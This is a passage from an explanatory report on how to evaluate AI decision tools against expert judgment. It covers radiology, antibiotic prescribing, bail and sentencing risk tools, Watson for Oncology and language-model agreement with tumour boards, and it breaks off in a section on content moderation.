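Doctors' decisions can also differ because of their skill or their threshold for making a diagnosis. *The role of diagnostic skill*, published by Microeconomic Insights, summarises a study in which Chan, Gentzkow and Yu separated the two, using 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. For each radiologist, they calculated a diagnosis rate, the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia, and a miss rate, the share who left with undiagnosed pneumonia. Some of the missed patients came back within days and were diagnosed then.

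The study found that radiologists with higher diagnosis rates also had higher miss rates on average. If X-rays are assigned to radiologists at random, differences in their thresholds for diagnosis cannot explain this, because among equally skilled radiologists, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases.

The two rates are sometimes enough to rank a pair of radiologists by skill. Suppose radiologist A diagnoses pneumonia in 10% of patients and misses it in 1%.

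| Radiologist | Diagnosis rate | Miss rate | Compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 12% | 1.5% | Less skilled |
| C | 9% | 2.5% | Less skilled |
| D | 9% | 1.4% | Could be equally skilled, with a stricter threshold |

B makes more diagnoses than A but still misses more cases. C makes fewer diagnoses than A, but that cannot account for all of C's extra misses. If A diagnosed one percentage point fewer patients, its miss rate could rise by at most one point, to 2%, which is still below C's. D has few enough extra misses that a stricter threshold could explain them.

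The study also estimated a full model of skill and preferences, which needs stronger assumptions. In this model, the average radiologist treated a missed case as 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. Less skilled radiologists therefore had good reason to diagnose more patients, because they were less sure who was healthy. Giving all radiologists the same skill would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39%, while giving them the same preferences would reduce it by 29%.

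A hospital that told its radiologists to match an AI's diagnosis rate could therefore harm patients. In the study's simulations, imposing one threshold on all radiologists reduced unnecessary diagnoses but increased missed ones, and patients did worse overall.

Selective labels are less of a problem when a test result arrives whatever the doctor decides. Ribers and Ullrich (2020), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*, studied Danish doctors who treated suspected urinary tract infections. The doctors sent urine samples to a laboratory but had to decide on antibiotics several days before the results came back. The results showed which patients had a bacterial infection, both among those who got antibiotics and among those who did not.

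The researchers trained a model to predict infection from patients' records, then estimated three quantities for each clinic. The first two were how well doctors used the information in the records and how well they used what they learned during the visit. The third was how much weight they gave to the harm antibiotics do by promoting resistant bacteria. On average, doctors gave the harm from one prescription slightly more than half as much weight as the benefit of curing one patient, but this varied between clinics.

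The distinction between skill and threshold matters because two policies that cut prescriptions equally can affect patients differently. The table shows the researchers' simulations of two policies, one that gives doctors the model's predictions and one that makes doctors more reluctant to prescribe.

| Change in | Doctors get predictions | Doctors become more reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| All prescriptions | −25.4% | −25.4% |
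| Prescriptions without a bacterial infection | −44.4% | −33.4% |
| Bacterial infections treated | −13.2% | −20.0% |

Predictions do better than greater reluctance on both kinds of error because they help doctors distinguish infected patients from uninfected ones, while reluctance only moves the threshold for treatment. Even with predictions, though, doctors would treat fewer real infections immediately.

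The Danish design still leaves some selection. It covers only patients whose doctors ordered a laboratory test, and doctors may test the patients they are unsure about. The researchers found evidence that information from rapid tests in the clinic was unlikely to drive the decision to order a laboratory test, but the results may still not apply to patients whom doctors treat or send home without one.

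### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Randomly withholding advice measures how far experts follow it, and can also show whether it improves their decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool recommended either cash bail or release without a payment. The trial covered 1,891 first-arrest cases and randomised whether the judge saw the tool's recommendation in each.

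The trial uses simple arithmetic to get around the problem of selective labels. A judge can err by releasing someone who then commits a crime, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed one. The first error appears in the records as a release followed by an arrest. Researchers can't count the second directly, because they can't observe what people given cash bail would have done if released without it.

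Random assignment makes the two groups of defendants alike, so both should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Each of these people is either released or given needless bail. If one group has 20 more people released without incident than the other, it must have about 20 fewer people given needless bail.

| Invented example, per 1,000 cases | Advice hidden | Advice shown | Difference |
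|---|---|---|---|
| Released, then arrested | 120 | 130 | +10 |
| Released, no arrest | 480 | 500 | +20 |
| Given cash bail | 400 | 370 | −30 |
| Needless cash bail | Unknown | Unknown | −20 |

In this example, the advice causes ten more mistaken releases and prevents 20 needless demands for bail. That is ten fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases, although the total number of mistakes remains unknown. The advice does more harm than good if one mistaken release is more than twice as bad as one needless demand for bail.

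In the actual trial, seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the overall rate of mistakes or the rate of either kind.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. The trial had no cases decided that way, so they could only calculate a range of possible results. The tool would have demanded needless bail more often than the judge did. The judge was better than the tool if needless bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. At lower ratios, the data did not show which was better. The analysis used interim data from about 40% of the cases enrolled, so the final results may differ.

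This is compatible with the finding that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than an algorithm. That study held the release rate fixed and tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants. The Wisconsin analysis tested the tool's actual recommendations, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. A tool can rank people well and still give poor advice if its designers set the threshold for bail too low. The tools and courts also differed, so the results from one may not hold in the other.

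### More releases without more reoffending

The RAND study compared outcomes between judges who often followed recommendations to release defendants and judges who rarely did. The first group released more than three times as many defendants, yet there was no difference in reoffending between the defendants assigned to the two groups.

Counting everyone assigned to a judge largely avoids the selective labels problem. If a judge prevents crimes by detaining more people, the crime rate among all of that judge's defendants is lower. The comparison is fair if the two groups of judges saw similar defendants. Anwar and colleagues conclude that judges who rarely followed the tool could release more people without affecting public safety.

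That is strong evidence that much of the extra detention achieved little, but weaker evidence that the tool is good at distinguishing defendants by risk. A judge who released everybody would follow every recommendation to release, even without reading them, so a high score on this measure partly reflects leniency. The study in the mid-Atlantic city also found that judges who released a larger share of defendants did not have higher misconduct rates among the people they released.

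The judges' ages, their previous jobs and the areas they represented all helped to predict how often they followed the tool. But the characteristics the researchers observed left half of the variation between judges unexplained. It would be a mistake to treat all of that half as arbitrary, as it would be with the unexplained part of a gap between sites.

### When judges have other lawful aims

Outcomes show who predicted better, but prediction may not be the judge's only job. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied the introduction of Virginia's sentencing tool. The tool influenced judges. People convicted of nonviolent offences whose scores just qualified them for an alternative to jail or prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just failed to qualify. But overall incarceration for nonviolent offences did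 not change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

One reason was age. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the tool gave them higher scores. Judges were often lenient with them anyway, in line with a long tradition of treating the young as less to blame.

| Effect on young defendants, relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had fully followed the tool |
|---|---|---|
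| Chance of jail or prison | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

An evaluator who looked only at reoffending would count many of these lenient sentences as mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac argue that, for this reason, earlier studies may have exaggerated judges' prediction errors. They expect judges' reluctance to lock up young people to affect bail decisions too.

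This objection is strongest for sentencing, where the law lets judges consider blame and punishment as well as risk. It is weaker for the mid-Atlantic city, where bail judges could legally consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also got similar results within groups defined by age, race, education and the seriousness of the charge, so sympathy for the young is unlikely to explain why most judges did worse than the algorithm.

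New York is less clear. State law requires judges to choose the conditions needed to ensure that a person returns to court, and they may not detain someone as a danger to the public. But they must also consider a list of factors, including whether the alleged crime caused serious harm, and some of these factors may not predict attendance. A Manhattan judge who refuses release because of such a factor may be following the law while departing from the tool's recommendation.

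Resources can matter too. Virginia's courts gave alternative sentences more often where more mental health and drug treatment was available. A judge with no treatment programme nearby may agree that a defendant is low risk and still have nowhere to send them.

Even if a judge cares only about reoffending, one case is not enough to show that the judge was wrong; that takes outcomes from many cases. Reoffending is hard to predict: when Stevenson and Doleac built their own model to predict it in Virginia, the model explained less than 3% of the variation. If a judge releases ten people who each have a 20% chance of reoffending, about two will reoffend even though the judge assessed all ten correctly.

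### Arrests depend on the police

Courts usually measure new crime by new arrests, which depend on policing as well as on what defendants do. Suppose 20% of released defendants in each of two counties commit a crime. If police arrest half the offenders in one county and a quarter in the other, the recorded rates will be 10% and 5%. An evaluator could wrongly conclude that judges in the first county were worse at choosing whom to release.

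The same problem can affect the tool. Stevenson and Doleac point out that a person's number of past convictions may reflect racial differences in policing and prosecution as much as criminal activity. A tool that learned from such records could then seem accurate because the same policing patterns affect the new arrests used to test it.

Comparing judges within one city reduces the problem because the same police forces operate whichever judge hears the case. Angelova and colleagues also repeated their analysis using only missed court dates, which police activity affects much less, and got similar results. Missed court dates are still an imperfect measure for comparing sites, since attendance may depend on how far people live from the court and whether it sends reminders.

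### What can serve as an outcome in medicine

Medical outcomes have similar gaps, as Obermeyer (2023) describes for patients who may be having a heart attack. A test result can show whether a patient was really at risk, but it exists only if a doctor ordered the test. An algorithm may rate an untested patient as high risk, but the doctor may have seen something reassuring in a physical examination that the algorithm couldn't access.

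Obermeyer suggests two solutions. One is to look for heart attacks, deaths and other serious events among untested patients soon after the visit. If many of those the algorithm rated high risk have such events, doctors probably should have tested more of them. The other is to find something that changes how often doctors test but is unrelated to how ill the patients are. If chance sends similar patients to a team that tests more, the results of the additional tests show whether they were worth doing.

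Neither solution fully resolves a disagreement about treatment. If an AI recommends surgery and the doctors choose radiotherapy, evaluators can see whether the patient survived after radiotherapy, but not whether the patient would have survived after surgery. They then need a trial or a comparison of similar patients who got different treatments.

### Why checking only disputed cases misleads

A hospital that saves money by checking only the cases where its doctors and the AI disagreed will miss the errors they share. It can still learn whether the doctors or the AI made more mistakes, but the same AI may look much better at one site than at another.

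In the earlier example of three hospitals, the AI is wrong in 1,000 of 10,000 cases at each. Experts at one hospital ignore its advice, while those at another switch to its answer in 80% of disagreements.

| Per 10,000 cases | Experts ignore the AI | Experts defer |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 2,000 | 400 |
| AI errors among the disagreements | 875 | 175 |
| AI errors among the agreed cases | 125 | 825 |
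| All AI errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An evaluator who checked only the disagreements would find five times as many AI errors at the first hospital as at the second, although the AI is equally accurate at both. Experts at the second hospital defer to the AI more often, so more of its errors are in cases where the expert and the AI agree.

The difference between the experts' and the AI's error counts is the same in the disagreements as in all cases, because cases where both are wrong add equally to both counts. At the first hospital, the experts are wrong in 1,125 of the disagreements and the AI in 875. The difference is 250, as it is across all 10,000 cases.

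An evaluator can estimate the total number of AI errors by also checking a random sample of the agreed cases, as the FDA recommends. At the hospital that defers, a 10% sample would contain 960 agreed cases, of which about 83 would be AI errors. Multiplying that by ten and adding the 175 errors found among the disagreements gives about 1,000. The same procedure would give about 1,000 at the first hospital, so the evaluator would see that the AI performs equally well at both.

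## Deciding whether a local practice is legitimate: cancer treatment

A hospital may find, after adjusting for its mix of cases, that its doctors treat some cancers differently from what the AI recommends. Patient outcomes would be the best evidence of which treatment is better, but they take years to collect. In the meantime, the hospital has to judge whether its doctors have a good reason to differ, which would make the difference legitimate practice variation rather than evaluator bias.

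### Reasons that can justify a difference

A reviewer can check each of the usual reasons against records.

| Reason | Evidence to ask for | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Written guideline | A guideline, in force on the date of the decision, that recommends the local treatment for this kind of patient | A guideline that allows both treatments |
| Evidence from local patients | Data showing that they respond to the treatment differently or tolerate it less well | A general belief about the population |
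| Approval or reimbursement | The regulator's or insurer's list on that date | Proof that insurance covers the local treatment, if it covers the AI's too |
| Resources | A record that the equipment or staff were unavailable or too far away | Spare capacity that the hospital would like to use |
| The patient's wishes | A note that the patient heard about both options and chose one | The doctor's guess at what patients want |

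Keikes and colleagues designed a method for checking an AI's advice against a written guideline. For each case, the reviewer lists every treatment option, records what the Dutch guideline and Watson advise on each, and scores the match from −2 to +2. Unlike a yes/no comparison, the score reflects how far apart the two are. Recording the doctors' own choice as well would show whether they, rather than Watson, had departed from the guideline.

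Accurate evidence about the local population does not always justify overriding the AI. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients*, point out that about 15% of lung cancers in Europe and America have a mutation in the EGFR gene, compared with half or more in China. But this difference is a reason to test each patient's tumour, because an AI can take the result into account. At their hospital in Changsha, 65% of the patients had no recorded test result.

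A doctor who cannot prescribe a drug because it is not approved or reimbursed is right to use another. That doesn't show the AI was wrong to recommend the first drug, and the patient may still be worse off without it. The hospital should count such a case as legitimate and also report it to whoever decides which drugs to cover.

### When local custom is not a reason

John Wennberg, an American doctor who studied why neighbouring areas had very different rates of the same operations, divided medical care into effective, preference-sensitive and supply-sensitive care. A difference in practice between two hospitals means something different for each type of care.

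Effective care is treatment whose benefits clearly outweigh its harms for nearly every eligible patient, so almost all of them should get it. One example is surgery for an early colon tumour in someone fit enough to have it. A hospital that provides such care less often than others is probably undertreating people, and its doctors' long-standing habits don't justify that.

Preference-sensitive care involves a choice between reasonable options with different drawbacks. Many women with early breast cancer can have either the lump removed, followed by radiotherapy, or the whole breast removed. The right rate for each operation is the rate at which well-informed patients would choose it. Two hospitals can legitimately have different rates if their patients want different things, but not if the surgeons at one of them prefer to remove the breast.

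Some care, such as follow-up scans, specialist visits and days in hospital, is supply-sensitive, meaning that its frequency depends on an area's capacity. Wennberg found that areas with more beds and specialists used more of this care, often without any clear gain in health. Spare capacity is therefore a poor reason for doing more than the AI recommends, although a shortage can justify doing less.

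Doctors sometimes reject a local practice when they reconsider it. *Physicians' Perceptions of and Satisfaction With Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Treatment* (Emani, Rui and colleagues) describes a tumour board in India that changed its treatment decisions in 136 of 1,000 cases after seeing Watson's information. In 55% of those cases, Watson had provided recent evidence about newer treatments. The board's original choices in these cases were differences in practice, but its members no longer thought them justified.

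### What the Watson studies recorded

Researchers who compared Watson with doctors in Asia and Europe usually blamed low agreement on local practice. They recorded the reasons for disagreement in individual cases much less often.

| Place and cancer | Sample | Agreement rate | Reasons counted case by case | Reasons suggested without a count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incheon, South Korea: stomach | 65 patients | 41.5% strict, 87.7% loose | A different treatment after surgery (19), different drugs for metastatic cancer (11), cost (3), clinical trials (3), medical history (2) | Differences between Korean and US practice |
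| Incheon: colon and rectum | 69 patients | 46.4% strict, 87.0% loose | None | Insurance, side effects, Watson's preference for older drugs |
| Changsha, China: lung | 149 patients | 42.3% strict, 65.8% loose | Chemotherapy and radiotherapy in sequence (34), Chinese drugs (7) | Weaker patients, prices, patients' preferences |
| Beijing, China: lung | 165 patients | 73.3% | Chinese drugs (28) | |
| Bangkok, Thailand: four cancers | 313 pairs of treatments | 53% identical | A few examples | Cost, patients' preferences, newer treatments |
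| Copenhagen, Denmark | 31 virtual patients | About a third | None | US guidelines, US studies |

Doctors say that local conditions matter. In a survey of 51 Chinese oncologists that Emani and colleagues cite, two-thirds wanted Watson to include data on locally available treatments. Oncologists in Mexico objected to recommendations that were costly or departed from Mexican guidelines. These complaints are believable, but a survey cannot show how many disagreements each problem caused.

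### Drug approval and insurance

Drug approval is the easiest reason to verify because regulators publish approval dates. It accounts for most of the mismatches in the Beijing study, where doctors used the two Chinese drugs mentioned earlier.

Doctors in a Chinese breast cancer study had one good reason and one doubtful reason for departing from Watson's advice. The study covered 302 patients, according to *Evaluating AI-driven precision oncology for breast cancer in low- and middle-income countries* (Salazar-Garcés, Morales-Urrutia and colleagues, 2026). Watson agreed with the doctors on 77% of treatments given after surgery but only 27.5% of those for metastatic cancer. Wu and colleagues give two causes for the low figure. Watson recommended CDK4/6 inhibitors, a class of drugs that China had not yet approved, which fully justifies choosing something else. The doctors also preferred combinations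 of chemotherapy drugs where Watson recommended one drug at a time. *Evaluating the Concordance Between ChatGPT and Multidisciplinary Teams in Breast Cancer* (Umihanic, Osmanovic and colleagues, 2025) notes that 43% of the patients received combinations, although the US guideline cited no evidence that these work better. Unless the doctors had other evidence, this part of the disagreement looks like custom.

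Insurance seems to have mattered less in Korea than it first appears. In *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019) examined stomach cancer at Gil Medical Center in Incheon and listed a reason for each of the 38 disagreements under the strict rule. Only three arose because a patient refused an uninsured drug over its cost. Insurance may also explain the 11 disagreements over metastatic cancer, because Korea's national scheme did not cover some of the combinations Watson recommended. Choi and colleagues describe all 11 of these patients as having HER2-positive tumours, but their other tables show only nine such patients in the whole study, five of them among the disagreements.

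Insurance rules can also support a treatment of doubtful value. Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019), in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*, studied 69 patients at the same hospital. Some patients with advanced rectal cancer received an older drug, fluorouracil, because insurance did not cover the expensive one that both Watson and the doctors recommended. That is a legitimate reason to use the older drug, but coverage alone does not justify a treatment. Korean insurance also paid for fluorouracil-based chemotherapy in patients with advanced cancers of a genetic type called MSI-high, who may not benefit from it according to the US guideline.

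### Guidelines that allow more than one treatment

Watson and the Incheon doctors could both follow a guideline and still disagree. Kim and colleagues checked both sets of colorectal cancer recommendations against the US guideline. The doctors complied with it in 97% of cases and Watson in 93% (88% in another part of the paper), but the doctors' choice matched Watson's first choice in only 46%. The guideline often permits several treatments, so complying with it could not justify choosing one permitted treatment over another.

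Half of the stomach cancer disagreements involved 19 patients who had undergone surgery and whose doctors chose the chemotherapy drug S-1 alone. Watson recommended chemotherapy with radiotherapy for 13 of them. Choi and colleagues explain that Korean doctors generally use chemotherapy without radiotherapy at this stage, but they do not show that Korean patients do better on it. For the other six, Watson recommended capecitabine and oxaliplatin, a combination that was also allowed in Korea, so national practice does not explain those disagreements. The reviewer would need to know why the doctors preferred S-1 for these six patients.

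Thirty of the 38 disagreements were also mild, because Watson had listed the doctors' choice as a treatment for consideration. Only the other eight would count as disagreements under the loose rule.

Low agreement on older patients needs careful interpretation, because doctors may be treating them either less or more aggressively than the AI advises. The review *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* gives an agreement rate of 48.9% for a larger Korean study of colon cancer, *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology, a Cognitive Computing Decision Support System*, by Lee, Ahn and colleagues (2018). Among patients aged 70 and over, the rate was 20.2%. Kim and colleagues found that Watson did not recommend oxaliplatin for patients over 70, because the drug can damage nerves. If the same rule affected the larger study, the doctors may have been treating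 older patients more aggressively than Watson advised, rather than undertreating them.

Sometimes the evidence may favor the AI's recommendation over the local practice. Several studies that Kim and colleagues cite found that patients with stage II, MSI-high colon cancer do not benefit from fluorouracil-based chemotherapy after surgery. Watson recommended only monitoring for these patients, whereas most doctors might give chemotherapy if there were other signs of high risk. A hospital that reclassified such disagreements as local practice could be excusing a treatment that has side effects and no benefit.

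### Claims about local patients

In Changsha, the agreement rate depended heavily on an untested claim about Chinese patients. The doctors' treatment differed from Watson's recommendation in 51 of 149 lung cancer cases. In 34 of these, the doctors gave chemotherapy and radiotherapy one after the other, whereas Watson recommended giving both at once. Liu and colleagues say this is because Chinese patients usually have a weaker physique than Western ones and often cannot tolerate the combined treatment. In seven other cases, the doctors used Chinese drugs that studies in China had found to be as effective as the alternatives.

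Liu and colleagues calculate that counting both groups as matches would raise agreement from 66% to 93%. However, the two reasons are not equally well supported. Counting only the seven cases with Chinese drugs would raise agreement to 70%, so the other 23 percentage points depend on the claim about physique.

The study did not test that claim. It reports neither fitness scores for the 34 patients nor the number of patients at the hospital who had started the combined treatment but failed to finish it. Watson had also classified the doctors' choice as "not recommended" in at least 27 of these cases. If the combined treatment prolongs the lives of patients who can tolerate it, giving it to nobody would harm those patients, even if the average patient in Changsha is frail.

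In one case, doctors had a well-documented reason for treating a patient's active tuberculosis before the stage III lung cancer. The standard cancer treatment could have spread the tuberculosis rapidly, and Watson did not take the tuberculosis into account.

If national practice explains how often Watson agrees with doctors, agreement should be similar at hospitals in the same country. For colorectal cancer, Watson agreed with doctors on 91% of 250 patients in Shanghai but only 66.9% of 175 patients in Wenzhou, according to Mao, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer*. That 24-point gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The hospitals may have had different patients or used different versions of Watson, but "Chinese practice" alone cannot explain the difference.

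*Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* covers a Chinese study in which agreement also varied by cancer. It was above 90% for ovarian cancer, 83% for lung cancer and 64% for colorectal cancer, though the groups were small. To explain this difference, a reason such as cost or physique would have to affect treatment for colorectal cancer much more than for ovarian cancer.

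Survival data have not settled the question. Wu and colleagues describe two studies of colorectal cancer in which patients lived longer if their treatment matched Watson's advice. But patients with advanced cancer were less likely to get matching treatment and more likely to die, so their illness could explain at least some of the difference.

### When a hospital judges its own practice

A study at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), used better safeguards than most. It compared 313 pairs of treatments, each with one recommended by Watson and one chosen by the patient's doctor. The two treatments were identical in 166 pairs. A panel of the hospital's oncologists judged the treatments in the other 147 without knowing which was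 Watson's. The study included only cases where Watson's treatments were available in Thailand, so lack of approval cannot explain the mismatches.

| Panel's verdict on the 147 mismatches | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both treatments acceptable | 53 |
| Only the doctor's treatment acceptable | 47 |
| Only Watson's treatment acceptable | 19 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

The panel therefore rejected Watson's treatment 75 times and the doctor's 47 times. For breast cancer, it rejected the two almost equally often (Watson's 36 times and the doctor's 33, out of 126). An evaluator who treated the doctors' decisions as the local standard would have missed this, because many of those decisions did not meet the standard of the hospital's own specialists.

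The panel's test cannot show whether the local standard was a good one. "Acceptable" meant consistent with the hospital's practice, so the panel could reject a treatment because it was unfamiliar. The panel also judged in 2019 what doctors had chosen in 2017 and 2018, so it may have rejected some treatments only because practice had changed. It did not review the pairs in which Watson and the doctors chose the same treatment. They may have shared some errors in those pairs too, since the panel rejected both treatments in 28 of the pairs it did review.

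Suwanvecho and colleagues, whose study IBM funded, did not collect the reasons systematically. In its notes on a few cases, the panel mentioned side effects in a 75-year-old and the price of a drug. In one lung cancer case, the panel preferred Watson's choice because it was cheaper than the doctor's, so cost does not always count against the AI.

The evidence from Copenhagen is weaker. Tupasela and Di Nucci report that two explanations for the low agreement there came out of discussions between the oncologists and IBM: Watson followed US guidelines, and it gave more weight to US studies. One doctor said in an interview that Europeans completely discarded some studies that American doctors considered important. The Danish doctors trusted Nordic research more because it could draw on registries covering the whole population.

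Denmark has national guidelines written by expert panels, so a reviewer could have checked the first explanation for each of the 31 virtual patients. Tupasela and Di Nucci don't describe such a check, and they say it is unclear whether adapting Watson to Danish guidelines would have raised agreement. The second explanation is a judgment about evidence, so to test it, someone would have to identify the studies behind each disputed recommendation and ask specialists from outside both countries to assess them.

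### Reclassifying four differences at Guy's Cancer Centre

Localisation means changing an AI's recommendations to fit a site's accepted practice. In *Augmentation of a multidisciplinary team meeting with a clinical decision support system*, Martin, Ruta and colleagues estimated the effect of localising Watson at Guy's Cancer Centre in London. They used the records of 213 women with breast cancer that had not spread to distant organs.

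Two teams, each with one oncologist and one surgeon, decided how to treat every patient, then saw Watson's options and could change their decisions. The same four doctors later met as a panel and agreed on the best local treatment for each patient, which served as the reference standard. The researchers measured agreement on the treatment plan, such as whether to give chemotherapy, and on the more detailed treatment type, such as which drugs or operation to use.

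The panel then reviewed the cases where Watson had differed from it and identified four differences between US and UK practice:

- giving carboplatin before surgery for triple-negative breast cancer, a type that lacks the three usual targets for drugs;
- avoiding capecitabine after surgery in patients with oestrogen-receptor-positive cancer who had already had chemotherapy;
- avoiding capecitabine after surgery in patients who had already had carboplatin;
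- the use of pertuzumab after surgery when the cancer had not reached the lymph nodes.

The researchers could not retrain Watson. Instead, they counted disagreements of these four kinds as matches.

| Agreement with the panel | Treatment plan | Treatment type |
|---|---|---|
| Watson, original | 85% | 70% |
| Watson, after reclassification | 92% | 89% |
| First team of doctors | 96% | 93% |
| Second team of doctors | 92% | 82% |

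The carboplatin rule accounts for about 60% of the reclassified disagreements on treatment type, and the two capecitabine rules account for all of those on treatment plan. A few specific rules could therefore explain much of the gap, and identifying them is more useful to a hospital than saying only that practice differs. For lobular cancer, a less common type, agreement on the treatment plan stayed at 67%. That figure is uncertain because there were only 18 such patients, but a reviewer of the remaining disagreements might reasonably start there.

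However, the study does not show that the reclassified disagreements were legitimate. The panel chose the rules after seeing where Watson had disagreed with it, and a panel allowed to add rules this way can reclassify almost any disagreement, including those caused by its own mistakes. Martin and colleagues do not cite a guideline, trial or funding decision for any of the four rules. If some patients would have benefited from capecitabine, for example, two of the rules led the study to count undertreatment as agreement.

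The 89% is also the highest agreement these four rules could achieve, because the researchers re-examined only the disagreements, as at Manipal. A retrained Watson would apply the rules to every patient they covered, including some for whom the panel had made an exception. Out of every 100 patients, 70 matched on treatment type at first and reclassification added 19. If Watson's advice for five of the original 70 no longer matched the panel's under the new rules, agreement would be 84%.

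The reference standard favoured both Watson and the two teams of doctors. The panel knew Watson's options, which could have drawn its decisions towards them. This effect was probably small, because seeing the same options had changed only one of the first team's decisions and three of the second's. A larger problem is that each team supplied half of the panel, so the doctors were partly agreeing with themselves. Even so, the second team matched the panel on only 82% of treatment types, 11 percentage points less than the first, which shows that "local practice" was not one fixed standard even among four colleagues.

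Martin and colleagues then used the reclassified results to look for patients who might not need a full discussion by the hospital's tumour board. They built a decision tree that sent 40% of patients to Watson for a treatment plan, and Watson's plans matched the panel's for all of them. They reported that the tree would keep 100% of the cases with mismatched plans away from Watson, with a 95% interval of 100% to 100%. But there were only about 16 such cases, and they tested the tree on random halves of the same data they had used to build it. Wilson's method gives an interval of 81% to 100%, and even that is too optimistic for a tree chosen because it fitted these patients. They call for prospective studies before anyone uses such a system routinely.

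A stronger study would have doctors write the local rules, with a source for each, before they see any disagreements. Someone else would then apply the rules to a new set of patients, and a panel from other hospitals would judge the results without seeing the AI's advice. Several researchers at Guy's had worked for IBM, which is another reason for an independent test.

Designing an AI for local use doesn't guarantee high agreement with local doctors either. Salazar-Garcés and colleagues list a Chinese system, CSCO AI, that agreed with a Chinese hospital's doctors on 80.4% of 537 breast cancer patients and so disagreed on about a fifth. In a different Chinese study, Watson agreed with doctors on 76.5% of 132 patients, but the two results aren't a fair comparison of the systems because the patients and doctors differed.

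### Language models and tumour boards

Martin and colleagues warned that retraining Watson for every country might cost too much. Language models are cheaper to adapt because a hospital can add its guideline to the prompt. Most studies so far have compared a model with one hospital's tumour board, and their results resemble Watson's.

Liu, Wang and He (2026), in *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, reviewed research published from 2020 to early 2026 and found typical agreement rates of 62% to 76%. The top figure, 76.4%, comes from a study of ChatGPT-4 and 100 patients with various cancers, which also reports a kappa of 0.764. The two figures could match only if the expected chance agreement were zero, so one of them is probably wrong.

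Agreement is highest when the guideline is clear and the choice is simple. In one study in the review, ChatGPT-5 and a tumour board each decided how to treat 179 patients with stage II colon cancer. They agreed in 70.4% of cases when the options were monitoring, one type of chemotherapy or a stronger combination. When the only question was whether to give chemotherapy, agreement rose to 91.1%, so many of the disagreements were about how strong the treatment should be.

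Agreement falls for patients over 70, those in poor general health and those with rare cancers. The models also tend to recommend more treatment than the doctors do. In a study of gynaecological cancers, the AI consistently chose more aggressive options, while the tumour board gave more weight to quality of life. Many of these decisions depend on the patient's preferences, and a model without that information can make the right choice only by luck.

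The prompts often leave out such information. Umihanic and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4 with a breast cancer board in Tuzla, Bosnia and Herzegovina, using 91 newly diagnosed patients. In their example prompt, they gave the patient's age, the tumour's features and the absence of other illnesses, then asked for a treatment. They did not mention the country, the available drugs or what the patient wanted.

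Four oncologists, two of them from outside the hospital, rated their agreement with ChatGPT's plans on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was 3.31. Ratings were higher for patients on standard chemotherapy and lower when it was uncertain whether the patient needed surgery or hormone treatment. Including outside raters was a good precaution, but the four often differed over individual patients (kappa 0.31), so some of the low ratings may be due more to the rater than to the plan.

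A study at one hospital cannot separate the causes of disagreement. ChatGPT gets a low rating whether it recommends a drug that Tuzla cannot obtain, a treatment that the patient would refuse, or the wrong treatment. Adding more patients from Tuzla would make the average more precise but would not show how often each of these happens. Comparing single-hospital studies does not help much either. In the review, agreement was 62% in a study of kidney cancer and 72% in a study of cancer of the larynx, but the studies also had different boards and patients, and the larynx study had only 25 patients.

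A hospital could learn more by running the same cases with three prompts. The first would contain only the clinical details, the second would add the local guideline and a list of available drugs, and the third would add the patient's recorded wishes. If agreement rose from 65% to 77% with the guideline and drug list, then to 82% with the patient's wishes, local rules would seem to account for about 12 points of the original disagreement and patients' wishes for about five. Repeating each prompt would show how much of the change came from inconsistency in the model, which was considerable in the gynaecological study of ChatGPT-5 described earlier.

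The added information must date from before the tumour board's decision. A note written afterwards, such as "patient prefers to avoid chemotherapy", may record what the doctors had already persuaded the patient to accept, and the model would then agree with the board because the prompt contained the answer. The model and the board still disagreed in 18% of cases, which could reflect errors by either or reasons that nobody wrote down. Tumour boards from other hospitals could judge those cases without seeing either recommendation, which would show whether the local board's choices were unusual.

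## Content moderation: different rules, languages and reviewers

In hospitals and courts, an AI advises and a person decides, but on a large social media platform, software often acts before a person does. Facebook removed about 23.8 million unpaid posts and comments in the EU in the first half of 2025, and software made 81% of those removals, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). A person may not look at such a removal unless the user later appeals or Meta audits it.

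Agreement can therefore mean that a moderator confirms the software's decision, or that an outside appeals body upholds it. It can also mean that annotators, people whom researchers or companies pay to label posts, choose the same label as the AI. A reversal on appeal overrides the AI's decision, but an annotator's disagreement usually does not.

### Four reasons for a gap between countries

Sites may apply different rules. This is a limited explanation within the EU, because platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms, according to the European Commission. When someone reports a post as illegal, Meta first checks it against its global Community Standards and considers national law only if the post passes. In that half-year, Facebook received 286,903 such reports in the largest category, "other illegal content". Meta removed content under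 its own rules in 39,239 cases and blocked it under national law in 4,801.

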